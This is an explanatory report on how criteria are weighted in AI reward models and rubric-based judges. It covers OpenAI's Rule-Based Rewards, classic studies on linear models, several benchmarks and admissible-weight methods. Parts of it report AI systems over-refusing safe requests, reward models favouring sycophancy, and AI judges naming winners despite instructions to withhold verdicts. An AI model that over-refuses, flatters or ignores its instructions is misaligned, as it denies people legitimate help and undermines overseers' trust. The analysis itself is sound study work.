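Mu and colleagues needed ranked responses to fit the weights, so they had a language model write four for each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request for malware, these could be a perfect refusal, a refusal that scolds the user, a reply that changes the subject, and working malware. The rules rank the perfect refusal first, the two flawed replies next and the malware last, so nobody has to say which they prefer. People labelled only 518 responses, to tune the grader's instructions.

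The fit uses a hinge loss, which for each ranked pair is

loss = max(0, 1 + total of the worse response − total of the better response)

The loss is zero once the better response scores at least 1 higher than the worse one, so larger weights don't reduce it further, and a mild penalty keeps them small. With so few weights, fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per response type are enough for a low error rate.

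### What the weights absorb

The total includes the reward model's score, so the weights have to correct for that model's errors. The table shows this for the malware request, using invented scores from two reward models. Model A scores responses only on helpfulness, while model B has already learned to score malware lower. For simplicity, each fault has one feature, and the correction is the smallest weight that puts every better response ahead by at least 1.

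| Response, in the policy's order | Score from A | Correction | Total | Score from B | Correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect refusal | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Scolds the user (joint second) | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| Changes the subject (joint second) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Provides the malware | 3.0 | −4.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |

The weight on malware is −4 with model A and 0 with model B, although the policy is the same. The weights measure how much the reward model has to be corrected before it ranks responses as the policy requires, so they would change if OpenAI replaced the reward model. They shouldn't be read as the developer's priorities, since a developer using model B would also object to malware, even though the fitted weights penalize only scolding.

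The weights therefore contain information about the original raters' tastes, but with the sign reversed. If raters liked long answers, the reward model will tend to favour three-paragraph refusals, and the fitted penalty on additional content will have to be larger to cancel this. Unlike in a regression on preferences alone, the size of the weights matters, because they have to outweigh the reward model's score, whose scale is already fixed.

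Adding rules corrected the trained models in opposite directions. When Mu and colleagues added rules to the helpfulness reward model, the share of the trained model's responses without disallowed content rose from 89.2% to 94.5%, and the share of safe requests it accepted fell slightly, from 95.6% to 93.7%. When they added rules to the reward model trained with annotators' safety ratings, which was overcautious even after the repair, the share of safe requests accepted rose from 75.3% to 91.7%, and the share of responses without disallowed content fell from 99.3% to 96.2%.

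OpenAI similarly says it tunes the rules' strength to enforce safety preferences without affecting the final reward more than necessary. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García et al., 2025) also uses a learned correction, in robotics. It starts with a rough reward, such as one an engineer wrote, and uses human preferences to learn an offset wherever they conflict with that reward. OpenAI does the reverse, starting with a reward learned from preferences and correcting it with rules.

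Even with a single reward model, the individual weights would be hard to interpret. Scolding the user is both its own feature and part of the "unacceptable" class, so the fit can split one penalty between two weights. OpenAI's *Safety RBR Gold Dataset and Weight Fitting Code* (2024) includes the fitting program with example responses and reward model scores. One could run the program with those scores, then with all of them set to zero, to see how much of each weight is a correction to the reward model's scores.

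### Fitted and hand-set weights

Mu and colleagues also tried setting the weights by hand. They gave the ideal class a weight of 1, acceptable responses with imperfect style ⅓, unacceptable and illogical ones −⅓, and disallowed content −1. In a second version, they multiplied these weights by ten. The table shows results for medium-sized models, trained with about 0.5% of the computing power used for the paper's largest ones.

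| Weights on the rules | Not unsafe | Not over-refusing | Hard refusals in the ideal style |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.2% | 95.6% | 0.0% |
| Fitted | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |
| Hand-set | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
| Hand-set, times ten | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% |

The paper's table of raw results appears to swap the headings for safety and over-refusal. It lists the model trained on annotators' ratings as 99.3% not over-refusing and 75.3% not unsafe, whereas the text describes that model as very safe but prone to refuse. This report uses the order that matches the text. However, two rows for a reward model with outdated safety data seem to fit the headings as printed.

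The fitted weights gave the best balance, but not by much. Compared with the unscaled hand-set weights, they were 3.4 points better on over-refusal, a little under two standard errors, and 1.7 points worse on safety. The differences from the hand-set weights multiplied by ten are clearer, at about three standard errors each. But the standard errors come from five checkpoints near the end of training, so they may not reflect how much a second training run would differ.

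The fitted and hand-set weights serve the same policy and put the same classes at the top and bottom, so comparing them doesn't set fitted values against stated ones. The hand-set values are evenly spaced for convenience and don't express a considered view of how much worse malware is than a lecture. Mu and colleagues label the two versions "underoptimized" and "overoptimized", which suggests that they were mainly testing strength.

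The size of the weights probably explains much of this. Multiplying the hand-set weights by ten made the model safer and more likely to refuse, and raised the rate of ideal style from 2.9% to 67.5%. The original weights were evidently too small to outweigh the reward model's own scoring of refusals.

But a difference in strength, meaning a single multiplier on all the weights, can't easily explain everything. The fitted weights look weaker than the unscaled hand-set ones when judged by how often the model refused, but much stronger when judged by style. The fitted version could also penalize different faults by different amounts, because it had 18 to 23 weights for each response type, while the hand-set version had the same five for all of them.

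A fairer test would keep the hand-set proportions and fit only the multiplier. The raw results include a row called "FixedOpt", which may be this test, but the paper doesn't explain it. That model was 96.4% safe and accepted only 83.5% of safe requests, with 86.3% of hard refusals in the ideal style. If FixedOpt is that test, fitting the multiplier alone wasn't enough to match the fitted weights on over-refusal.

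Stated weights also don't fully show a developer's priorities when the rule scores are added to a learned reward. *AutoRule* (2025) takes the plain average of yes-or-no scores on a set of rules and adds it to a reward model's score, so satisfying every rule is worth at most one point more than satisfying none. How much one point matters depends on the reward model, so two developers who publish identical rules and weights could end up with very different models.

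### The policy and the grader

Rule-Based Rewards use a weighted sum fitted to ranked pairs, much like the earlier cases, but the pairs follow a written ranking instead of raters' preferences. The weights therefore have no rater's liking for flattery, length or confidence to reproduce, which shows that fitting weights need not reintroduce raters' biases. The final reward still contains some of these biases because it includes the helpfulness model, which determines the reward for whatever the rules don't cover, including most of the writing style.

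Labels can be biased even when they are based on a written document. Gaebler and colleagues also started from one, but they had language models rank whole responses under it, and one model's rankings still led to a positive weight on sycophancy. In OpenAI's method, the grader answers narrow questions and the rules then determine the order. This leaves less room for the grader's overall impression, but it requires a policy precise enough to rank every response. Mu and colleagues concede that such a policy would be harder to write for something like a good essay.

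Anyone looking for unwanted values should therefore start with the people who wrote the policy. Mu and colleagues assume that the relevant stakeholders have already agreed on it and treat its design as outside the scope of their paper, but some of its choices are debatable. For example, a hard refusal can't rank as ideal if it offers anything beyond the refusal, so a reply that declines to explain how to make a weapon but suggests a safe alternative ranks below a bare apology. The fitted weights will reproduce that preference as closely as any other, though readers can at least find it in the rules and object to it.

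The grader is harder to inspect. On the hand-labelled responses, the largest grader averaged 93.6% accuracy, ranging from 82.9% on whether a response fully complies to 99.6% on threats. The smallest averaged 43.8%, which is worse than chance. Training with small graders mostly taught the model to refuse, and over-refusal declined as the grader grew, even though the policy hadn't changed.

Some of the grader's mistakes may not show up in the fit, because its answers also help to filter and rank the synthetic responses. If the grader doesn't label polite condescension as judgmental, a condescending refusal can pass as ideal, and a total that ranks it first will look correct, even on held-out data. The safety and style percentages in the table have a similar weakness, since they rely on the grader's answers to the same kinds of questions.

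Mu and colleagues therefore ran other checks on their largest models. On unsafe prompts from real chats, the grader and two separate safety classifiers each rated between 95% and 96% of the rule-trained model's responses safe. Researchers who didn't know which model had written each response judged 97.3% of that model's responses safe and found that it accepted 97.0% of safe requests. For the model trained on annotators' ratings, the figures were 100% and 84.7%. These results are good evidence that the grader reliably detects disallowed content and refusals, but weaker evidence that it detects subtler faults such as condescension. They also can't validate the policy, because the researchers were on the team and judged by the same standard.

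OpenAI's later methods keep the written policy but rely less on fitted weights. In OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment*, the reward model has access to the safety policies during training. For GPT-5, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, multiply two scores between 0 and 1:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Malware with a safety score of 0 gets no reward, however helpful it is, so no fitted penalty has to outweigh its helpfulness. Under the new policy, a refusal also gets more reward if it offers a constructive alternative, which the earlier rules for hard refusals discouraged. Both scores still come from reward models, so if one wrongly scored a vague answer as safe, that error would carry into the reward.

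## What fitted weights gain over equal or stated weights

OpenAI's fitted weights did only slightly better than the ones its researchers set by hand. Psychologists who studied expert judgment got similar results decades before language models, and they also tested the simplest alternative, giving every criterion the same weight.

Their main method, policy capturing, treats an expert much as Cao and colleagues treat an AI judge. A researcher shows the expert many cases described by the same few numbers, or cues, such as an applicant's test score and grades. The expert judges each case as a whole, and a regression of those judgments on the cues gives a weight for each cue. Henry Wallace, later US vice-president, proposed this in 1923 as a way to find out what was on a corn judge's mind. By the time *Comparison of Bayesian and Regression Approaches to the Study of Information Processing* (Slovic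 and Lichtenstein, 1971) reviewed research on how people use information in judgment, the field had several hundred studies, and regression was one of its two main approaches.

Policy capturing also lets researchers compare the fitted weights with the weights experts say they use. The two can differ even when experts describe their own judgments accurately. For example, a doctor may be right that blood pressure matters most in her judgments, but the regression will find little influence if every patient in the study has nearly the same blood pressure.

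A linear model fitted to an expert's judgments can predict real outcomes better than the expert does. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reviews studies that found this. In one, 26 of 29 clinical psychologists were less accurate than the models of their own judgments at distinguishing neurosis from psychosis by a personality test. The usual explanation is that experts follow a fairly stable policy but apply it erratically, and the regression keeps the policy while averaging out the lapses. The model also keeps any consistent bias, because that is part of the policy.

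### Why equal weights predict so well

Dawes calls a linear model "improper" if its weights weren't chosen to predict the outcome as well as possible. Equal weights are the simplest example. Professors at the University of Oregon rated 111 psychology graduate students on a scale from 1 (dropped out in academic difficulty) to 5 (outstanding). Dawes predicted these ratings from an entrance exam score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's previous college. When he put all three on the same scale and weighted them equally, the predictions had a correlation of 0.48 with the ratings. Regression weights fitted to half of the students and tested on new ones had a correlation of 0.38.

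The admissions committee's own ratings reached 0.19, but that figure comes from 23 students and could easily be off by 0.2. The difference between 0.48 for equal weights and 0.38 for fitted weights may also be partly luck. It shows only that fitting gained nothing here, not that equal weights are better in general.

One reason is that fitted weights, unlike equal weights, contain random error. Dawes says regression needs about 15 to 20 cases per predictor before it beats equal weights on new data. Half of the 111 students gives about 18 cases per predictor, so this dataset was within that range.

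The other reason is that a weighted total doesn't change much when its weights do, provided that the criteria tend to rise together. Take k criteria with the same spread, where each pair has a correlation of ρ. If the weights add up to one and Q is the sum of their squares, the correlation between the weighted total and the equal-weight total is

√( (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / (k × ((1 − ρ)Q + ρ)) )

For the earlier weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, Q is 0.44. The table shows how closely the total with these weights matches the total with three equal weights. The last column is based on the assumption that the score differences follow a bell curve.

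| Correlation between criteria | Correlation between the two totals | Pairs where both totals pick the same response |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.70 | 75% |
| 0 | 0.87 | 84% |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 91% |
| 0.8 | 0.99 | 95% |

One total gives accuracy three times the weight of warmth, and the other weights them equally. If accuracy and warmth have a correlation of 0.5, the two totals rank only one pair of responses in eleven differently, and in most of those pairs the responses have similar scores. This is probably also why Cao and colleagues could give an AI judge another judge's weights and lose only about two points of accuracy.

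Equal weights do worse when criteria conflict, as brevity and detail usually do. In the top row of the table, a quarter of the choices change. Dawes also requires that a higher score on each criterion predicts a better outcome whatever the other scores are. Detail doesn't meet this condition if it improves long answers but makes short ones worse.

Equal weights are also risky when a criterion is rarely relevant but decisive. Suppose a checklist has ten yes-or-no items, one of which is that the response contains no dangerous instructions. A dangerous response that meets the other nine scores 9, while a safe one with two small style faults scores 8. If the responses differ on danger in only 1% of pairs, getting all of those pairs wrong lowers agreement with raters by one percentage point, which an evaluator could easily overlook.

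Dawes's version partly protects against this because he first divides each predictor by its standard deviation. An item that 1% of responses fail has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so failing it lowers the score by 10 units, while an item that half of them fail has a standard deviation of 0.5, so failing it lowers the score by 2. In a checklist that counts raw answers, both failures lower the score by the same amount. But rescaling also gives large penalties to rare faults that are trivial, so it can't replace a judgment about what matters.

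Most of the studies Dawes reviews also had an outcome to check the judgments against, which preference data lacks. In a 1972 study, doctors recorded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity of each case. The ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a regression on the recorded features did predict survival. Dawes concludes that people are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining it. This is a good argument for splitting a verdict into criteria but a weaker one for fitting the weights to preferences, because the regression that worked was fitted to survival times. A regression fitted to the doctors' overall ratings would have been predicting something almost uncorrelated with survival.

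### A speech test and a retail test

Two AI evaluations from 2026 seem to disagree about whether fitting is worthwhile. *SpeechCritic* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) studied translated speech. Listeners heard an English sentence and two Japanese versions, A and B, chose the better version overall, and then compared the two on speaker, emotion, timing, pronunciation and audio faults. They could call a tie on any of these five dimensions but not on the overall choice. For each dimension, the researchers subtracted the share of listeners who favoured B from the share who favoured A, then added the five differences with equal weights.

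This equally weighted total predicted the majority's overall choice in 93.0% of 302 comparisons. A regression with separate weights for each dimension and extra terms for ties did so in 92.1%, a difference of about three comparisons, so the two did about equally well. On English–Spanish comparisons, where listeners agreed less, the equally weighted total was right in 82.6%.

The 93.0% probably makes the five dimensions look more complete than they are. The same three listeners made all six choices, starting with the overall one. Someone who has just picked A overall may lean towards A on timing as well (a halo effect). Huo and colleagues don't raise this possibility, but they caution that the result doesn't show that the dimensions cover everything or cause the overall preference.

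Allowing ties may also partly weight the dimensions. A listener who hears no clear difference in audio faults marks a tie, and that dimension adds nothing to the total. Listeners called a tie in more than half of their narrow judgments, so the few differences they noticed mostly decided each comparison.

Fitting helped much more in EcomWriteBench, the retail writing benchmark, where it raised agreement by 6.4 percentage points over equal weights. One set of fitted weights for all 69 tasks raised agreement from 82.52% with equal weights to 85.15%. Separate weights for each of 13 categories raised it to 87.09%, and separate weights for each task raised it to 88.96%. About 60% of the gain came from letting the weights vary by category and task.

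These figures are for new queries within tasks used to fit the regression. Liang and colleagues also left whole tasks out of the fit, one at a time, and tested the weights on them. Equal weights reached 82.59% on these tasks, the common weights 84.64% and the category weights 84.84%. The two-point gain from the common weights is unlikely to be due to chance, but the further 0.2 points from the category weights could be. An evaluator with a new kind of task and no labels for it should therefore expect about a third of the reported benefit.

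The gain also depends on the number of labels. The regression can fit each task separately, or it can add a penalty that pulls each task's weights towards its category's weights, and each category's weights towards the common weights. The table shows how agreement on new queries changes as the number of training pairs grows.

| Training pairs per task | One set of weights for all tasks | Each task fitted separately | Task weights pulled towards shared ones |
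|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 83.45% | 78.45% | 84.04% |
| 21 | 84.50% | 80.41% | 85.36% |
| 52 | 85.11% | 84.00% | 86.62% |
| 105 | 85.06% | 85.99% | 87.26% |
| All (about 210) | 85.15% | about 88.6% | 88.96% |

With 21 pairs or fewer, separate fits did worse than the 82.52% for equal weights, as Dawes would have predicted. But 52 pairs were enough for them to beat equal weights, far fewer than the 230 or more required by his rule, given that a task uses 15 or 16 criteria on average. The ban on negative weights probably helped by excluding the worst errors. Using only pairs on which the annotators were unanimous probably helped too. On a larger set that included pairs with some disagreement, the gain over equal weights fell to 4.6 points.

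The fitted weights improved predictions without being precise. For 81 of the 1,069 combinations of task and criterion, no pair of responses differed by more than half a point out of ten, so those weights come mostly from the shared weights. When Liang and colleagues refitted the category weights on resampled queries, the most heavily weighted category stayed the same 98% of the time for food delivery but only 51% of the time for user reviews.

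The two results are compatible. The speech study had one task, five criteria and a simple rule that already worked, which left little to gain. The retail benchmark covers product descriptions, customer service replies and recommendations that have to fit a fixed display format, and no single weighting suits them all. The speech listeners also judged the individual criteria themselves, while in the retail study AI judges scored the criteria and people chose the winners. Fitting can then raise agreement by giving less weight to criteria that the AI judges score noisily, so part of the gain may be unrelated to what the practitioners value.

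Some apparent gains from fitting come from matching the scale of the ratings. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) used scores from ten AI judges, each scoring answers on one quality, to predict ratings given by a language model playing 14 personas, such as a child, a professor and a CEO. The plain average of the ten scores explained 49.8% of the variation in the ratings, and two flexible fitted models explained about 57.5%. But a regression that only rescaled the plain average explained 54.4%. More than half of the improvement came from this rescaling, which doesn't change which response wins.

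### Weights that change with every prompt

If weights for each task beat common weights, weights for each prompt might do better still. ArmoRM, a reward model that Wang and colleagues published in 2024, was an early version of this idea. It scores a response separately on qualities such as correctness and verbosity. A small neural network called a gating network takes in the prompt and computes how much each quality should count:

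total = w₁(prompt) × score₁(response) + … + wₙ(prompt) × scoreₙ(response)

The weights can vary by prompt, so detail can count for more in a tutorial than in an answer to a yes-or-no question. Two responses to the same prompt get the same weights, so each comparison is still a weighted sum that anyone can check.

But someone who can check each comparison may still not know the developer's priorities. With a single list of weights, readers know in advance how any response will be scored. Even with the 1,069 weights of the retail benchmark, a reader can look up one task and object to its list. A gating network produces a new list for each prompt, and averages can hide what it has learned. Suppose accuracy gets a weight of 0.6 on most prompts but only 0.2 on the 5% in which the user states a political opinion, because raters liked agreement there. The average weight on accuracy is still 0.58,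 which doesn't show that the raters' bias has returned in the cases where it does the most harm.

Weights that change with the prompt can still be a clear statement of priorities that people can inspect and argue about, such as "accuracy counts for 0.7 in medical questions and 0.4 in poems." But people must be able to predict the weights for a new prompt from a rule short enough to read. A developer could test this by writing such a rule and comparing its weights with the network's on fresh prompts. If they match closely, the developer can publish the rule and score responses with it. Otherwise, the network's weights only record how it scored particular prompts.

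Some evidence suggests that the loss of clarity brings little gain in accuracy, at least on narrow tests. *ENCORE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a gating network like ArmoRM's to combine scores on ten safety rules. The network ranked 86.0% of pairs correctly on a set of safety tests, compared with 85.5% for equal weights. A gating network could help more on more varied prompts.

### Asking an AI which criterion matters more

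Weights can also vary by prompt without a gating network. Yang and colleagues show a language model the prompt and two criteria from its rubric, and ask which criterion is more important. They ask about each pair twice, once in each order, and count the criteria as equal if the answers conflict. If the model picks the same criterion both times, that criterion's weight should be α times the other's, where the researchers choose α. A standard calculation then finds the weights that best fit these ratios. If the comparisons contradict one another too much, the model can revise them.

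Suppose the model ranks accuracy above detail and warmth, and ranks those two equally. With α = 3, the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. In the first example, the more accurate response won only if accuracy had more than half of the weight. Accuracy's weight is α/(α + 2), so that response wins if α is above 2 and loses if it is below. The researchers' choice of α therefore determines how much warmth makes up for an error, because the model's answers only put the criteria in order.

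The method beat equal weights on all six benchmarks, by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points. On RubricBench, accuracy rose from 77.1% to 79.5%. Asking a model directly for numerical weights was less reliable and did worse than equal weights on two of the six. Yang and colleagues chose α and the revision threshold separately for each benchmark, so the gains may be slightly overstated, though accuracy hardly changed with α at values of 2 or more.

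Apart from those choices, the weights use no preference labels, so they can't pick up raters' habits through fitting. They reflect the language model's own priorities instead. These are easier to examine than a gating network's, because each weight comes from a set of plain comparisons, each with a short reason.

### Giving less weight to scattered scores

Li and colleagues' own method sets the weights from how scattered the scores on each rule are. They measure this by entropy, H, which is zero if every response gets the same mark and highest if all marks are equally common. The weight on a rule is proportional to

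e^(−H/2)

Rules with higher entropy were worse at picking out the response people preferred. In one dataset, the correlation between entropy and accuracy across the ten rules was −0.96. The weighting ranked 88.5% of the safety pairs correctly, three percentage points more than equal weights did. Most of that gain came from one of the five tests, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%.

Entropy measures how spread out the marks are, not whether they are right. A rule that gives 95% of responses the top mark and the rest the bottom mark has an entropy of 0.20. A rule with marks spread evenly over five levels has an entropy of 1.61 and gets about half as much weight. The even spread may come from guessing, or the responses may really differ that much. Li and colleagues offer a theorem to justify the penalty, but it assumes the point in question, that a high-entropy rule doesn't score better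 responses higher.

The method therefore favours rules that are easy to score. A rule against slurs will usually get clear, concentrated marks, while a rule about respecting someone's privacy requires finer distinctions and may get scattered marks. This difference doesn't show which rule is more important. The bias may happen to help with safety, because serious violations are often rare and obvious, and equal weights tend to undervalue rare violations.

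### When experts set the weights badly

Stated weights avoid these problems only if the people who write them choose well. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 rubrics that human experts had written for two benchmarks of professional and computing tasks. Five judges voted on whether each criterion was essential, and the researchers checked whether criteria with more votes carried more points. In 12 rubrics, every criterion received the same votes, so the votes could not be compared with the points. In 10 of the other 48, criteria with fewer votes tended to carry more points. The average rank correlation between points and votes was weak, at 0.195.

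Even when weights rank the criteria sensibly, an essential criterion may count for little. Aich and colleagues also calculated how much of the total score a response could keep after failing one essential criterion and meeting all the others. In the worst case for each rubric, the average was 95%. A long rubric divides the total among many criteria, so a response can fail an essential one and still score very high. Giving that criterion more weight may not be enough, and capping the total score when a response fails it may work better.

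The panel's votes are weaker evidence than they seem, because GPT-5.5 played all five specialists, who were invented for each task. In some of the 10 cases, the experts who wrote the rubrics may have known better, or they may have given points for difficulty instead of necessity. With only five votes per criterion, a rubric with few criteria could also come out negative by chance. Finding out how many of the 10 are real mistakes would require asking human specialists to defend or change the disputed weights.

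## Keeping every weighting the evidence allows

Fitting weights and having experts write them both produce a single list of numbers, but the evidence usually fits many lists. Pan and colleagues propose keeping all of them. An evaluator sets whatever limits on the weights they can defend, and every weighting within those limits belongs to the admissible weight set. A response wins only if it scores higher under every weighting in the set. Otherwise the evaluator withholds a verdict.

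To apply the rule, the evaluator subtracts B's score from A's on each criterion, then finds the smallest and largest weighted totals of these differences across all the weightings in the set. A wins if both totals are above zero, and B wins if both are below zero. If the range between them includes zero, neither wins.

In the earlier campus example, one weighting gives 0.35 to each of A's two strengths (naming two ways to travel and mentioning the cost) and 0.15 to each of B's (selecting one option and staying within 12 words). A then wins by 0.70 to 0.30, and swapping the weights gives B the same margin. A's lead therefore ranges from −0.40 to +0.40, so the rule gives no verdict. Suppose the evaluator thinks that visitors mainly need to know their options, and declares that each of A's strengths deserves a weight of at least 0.3. B's strengths then share at most 0.4, so A wins by at least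 0.2 and the evaluator doesn't need to choose exact weights.

An evaluator who assumes only that every criterion has positive weight can still decide some pairs. One option beats another if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none, which is called dominance. Tightening the limits on the weights can add verdicts but never reverse one. Pan and colleagues prove that any rule that decides more pairs than theirs must contradict some admissible weighting.

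The verdicts can therefore be certain even when the data can't determine the weights.

### Robust ordinal regression

Pan and colleagues take the rule from robust ordinal regression, a method for decisions with several criteria. *Ordinal regression revisited* (Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński, 2008) considers someone who has to rank many options and can confidently compare a few of them. Earlier methods picked one scoring function that reproduced those comparisons, which Greco and colleagues considered arbitrary when many functions would fit. Their method keeps every compatible function and produces two rankings. In the "necessary" ranking, one option is at least as good as another if every function scores it at least as high. In the "possible" ranking, one such function is enough. With no comparisons, the necessary ranking only places one option at least as high as another when it is at least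 as good on every criterion. As comparisons accumulate, the necessary ranking gains pairs and the possible ranking loses them, so the two converge. The functions are more general than weighted sums, because a criterion can matter more at the low end of its scale than at the high end.

Greco and colleagues illustrate the method with an executive choosing a sales manager. He ranks four candidates he has interviewed and later adds two he hasn't. No scoring function fits the longer ranking, and the method identifies two statements that can't both hold. He withdraws the one about a candidate he never met.

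### How comparisons narrow the set

Each preference adds one linear inequality that the weights must satisfy. Suppose there are two criteria, accuracy with weight w and warmth with weight 1 − w. Before any comparisons, w can be anything from 0 to 1.

| What the rater does | Inequality | Limit on w |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses a response that is 2 points more accurate and 1 point less warm | 2w − (1 − w) > 0 | above 1/3 |
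| Rejects a response that is 1 point more accurate and 2 points less warm | w − 2(1 − w) < 0 | below 2/3 |

The set of possible values for w, the weight on accuracy, now runs from 1/3 to 2/3. If a new response is 3 points more accurate than its rival and 1 point less warm, its lead is 3w − (1 − w), or 4w − 1. That is between 0.33 and 1.67, so the new response wins at every weight in the set. If it is only 1 point more accurate and 1 point less warm, its lead is 2w − 1, which ranges from −0.33 to +0.33, so the rule gives no verdict. Using a single estimate would produce a winner, but it would be the more accurate response at 0.55 and the warmer one at 0.45, although both estimates fit everything the rater has done.

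Only conflicts provide information. If the rater chooses a response that is better on both criteria, every weighting already predicted it.

With more criteria, each choice divides the space of weights along a flat boundary and rules out one side, as *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) describes for robots that learn from users' choices between paths. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) proves that random comparisons shrink the remaining set exponentially if the rankings are correct. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) notes that the average of the remaining weightings can match the true direction perfectly after one well-placed comparison, even though the uncertainty is still high.

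This method assumes that raters never make mistakes. If a rater's true accuracy weight is 0.6, the more accurate response in the undecided pair above scores 0.2 higher than the warmer one. Under the logistic model used earlier, the rater would still choose the warmer response about 45% of the time. That single choice would restrict w to values below 0.5 and permanently exclude the true weight, whereas a regression would treat it as one noisy label among many. The method therefore suits a few careful comparisons better than thousands of quick ones.

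### A test on individual raters

Pan and colleagues tested this on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair of responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and also gave an overall preference. For each of 80 raters, they took up to four early comparisons in which the rater's criterion scores conflicted, and used the overall preferences to narrow that rater's set of possible weightings. They then applied each set to the rater's later judgments, 4,847 in all.

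For 78 of the 80 raters, at least one weighting fitted all of the rater's comparisons. This is weaker support for weighted sums than it seems, because the raters supplied only 180 comparisons in total, and two or three comparisons per rater are easy to fit. For 14 of the 78, the comparisons did not rule out any weightings.

Dominance alone, which needs no comparisons, decided 3,369 of the later judgments, and the narrowed sets of weightings decided 110 more. The rater had an overall preference in 106 of those 110, and the verdicts from the narrowed sets contradicted it 16 times, or 15.1%. That is much better than guessing but far less reliable than dominance, which contradicted the rater's preference 0.7% of the time.

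| Most comparisons used per rater | Raters with no compatible weighting | Further verdicts | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 62 | 5 of 61 |
| 2 | 1 | 92 | 12 of 89 |
| 4 | 2 | 110 | 16 of 106 |
| 8 | 4 | 98 | 16 of 95 |

Using more comparisons didn't make the new verdicts more accurate. Using up to eight produced fewer new verdicts, partly because more raters made choices that no weighting could fit, and for those raters the method fell back to dominance. Inconsistent choices, or choices that weighted sums fit poorly, would explain this better than a shortage of data.

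With up to four comparisons, the method left 1,368 judgments undecided, but in about 1,230 of them the rater had no overall preference either. It decided 96% of the cases where the rater had a preference.

### What more verdicts cost

An evaluator can also declare limits without asking for comparisons. Pan and colleagues tried this on HUMAINE, a project that Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) describe in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. Participants in the US and UK chatted with two anonymous models side by side and compared them on task performance, communication style, fluidity, and trust, ethics and safety. They also named an overall winner.

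Pan and colleagues let each of the four weights range from 0.2 to 0.4, so no criterion could count more than twice as much as another. If three criteria favour A and one favours B, the three have a combined weight of at least 0.6 and the other has at most 0.4, so A wins. If two favour A, one favours B and one is tied, A's lead can fall to 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0, so the rule gives no verdict. With equal weights, A would win in both cases.

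The table divides 30,425 comparisons by how the criteria split. The last column shows how often the favoured model lost the participant's overall vote, leaving out overall ties.

| How the criteria split | Comparisons | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| One model dominates | 23,732 | 0.9% |
| Three against one | 756 | 3.9% |
| Two against one, with one tie | 2,222 | 13.1% |
| Equal weights give a tie | 3,715 | – |

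The declared limits raised the share of decided comparisons from 78.0% to 80.5%. Equal weights would have decided 87.8%, with an overall disagreement rate of 1.9% instead of 1.0%. For a leaderboard that averages thousands of votes, equal weights may well be the better choice. Withholding verdicts is more useful when someone can look at the undecided cases. The 2,222 comparisons in the third row make up 8% of the verdicts that equal weights give but contain 54% of the errors. A model trained on earlier errors found about as many errors in the same number of comparisons, so the set's advantage is mainly that it needs no training.

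The limits can also express a value that raters don't share. In another version, Pan and colleagues let the weight on trust, ethics and safety go as high as 0.55. A model that loses on that criterion and wins on the other three can then trail by 0.10, so the rule withholds a verdict in 238 of the 756 three-against-one cases. Participants with an overall preference sided with the safety criterion in only about 6% of those cases. A developer who withholds a verdict there is acting on their own view of safety rather than predicting participants' votes. A regression on those votes would probably have given safety a small weight, though the evidence for that is thin because participants called a tie on that criterion 65% of the time.

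### Whose atomic judgments

The low disagreement for dominance depends on using each person's own scores. To test this, Pan and colleagues returned to MultiPref and kept the rule and each rater's overall preference the same, but replaced the rater's criterion scores with the average of the other three raters' scores. On the 2,707 judgments that dominance could decide with either set of scores, disagreement rose from 0.6% to 28.8%. Using one other rater's scores instead of the average gave 29.9% on a slightly smaller set, so averaging did not cause the increase.

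Changing the weights cannot fix this, because a dominant response wins under all positive weights. Part of the gap must come from people perceiving the same response differently. Another part may come from a halo effect in the raters' own scores, which would make those scores "predict" the overall preference almost perfectly. If so, the 0.6% figure makes the rule look better than it is, and the peers' scores are a fairer test.

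AI scores have the same problem. When GPT-6.1-sol, an OpenAI model, scored the three criteria and a program applied dominance to the scores, the verdicts contradicted a randomly chosen rater in 56 of 153 cases (37%). The rate was also 37% for the open model Qwen3.8-27B. These samples contain more difficult cases than usual, so the rates aren't directly comparable with the 29% for human peers.

A rubric's wording adds further uncertainty. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses an OpenAI rubric for political bias with terms such as "legitimate viewpoints", which political traditions understand differently, so an AI judge has to settle on one reading. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) studies recording this kind of doubt by having raters mark every answer they consider reasonable. An evaluator could then declare a winner only if it wins under every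 admissible weighting *and* every reasonable set of scores. This would better reflect uncertainty in the scores but leave even more pairs undecided.

### AI judges that choose anyway

A judge that receives criteria without weights, as in the final rubrics from OpenAI's search, has to resolve conflicts between them itself or report that it can't. Pan and colleagues built TradeoffBench to test which it does. The tasks are simple, such as picking the larger of 66 and 11, and a program checks each answer for correctness, completeness, format, length and a required word.

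In the main test, six open-weight models did not have to read the answers. They received the dominance rule and a list showing which response was better on each criterion. The instructions were to label any conflict "underdetermined" and not to use weights, priorities or majority voting. With reasoning turned off, all six handled every case of dominance and equality correctly, but they also picked winners in the 1,345 conflicts, at rates from 9% for Mistral-Small-24B to 81% for GLM-4-9B.

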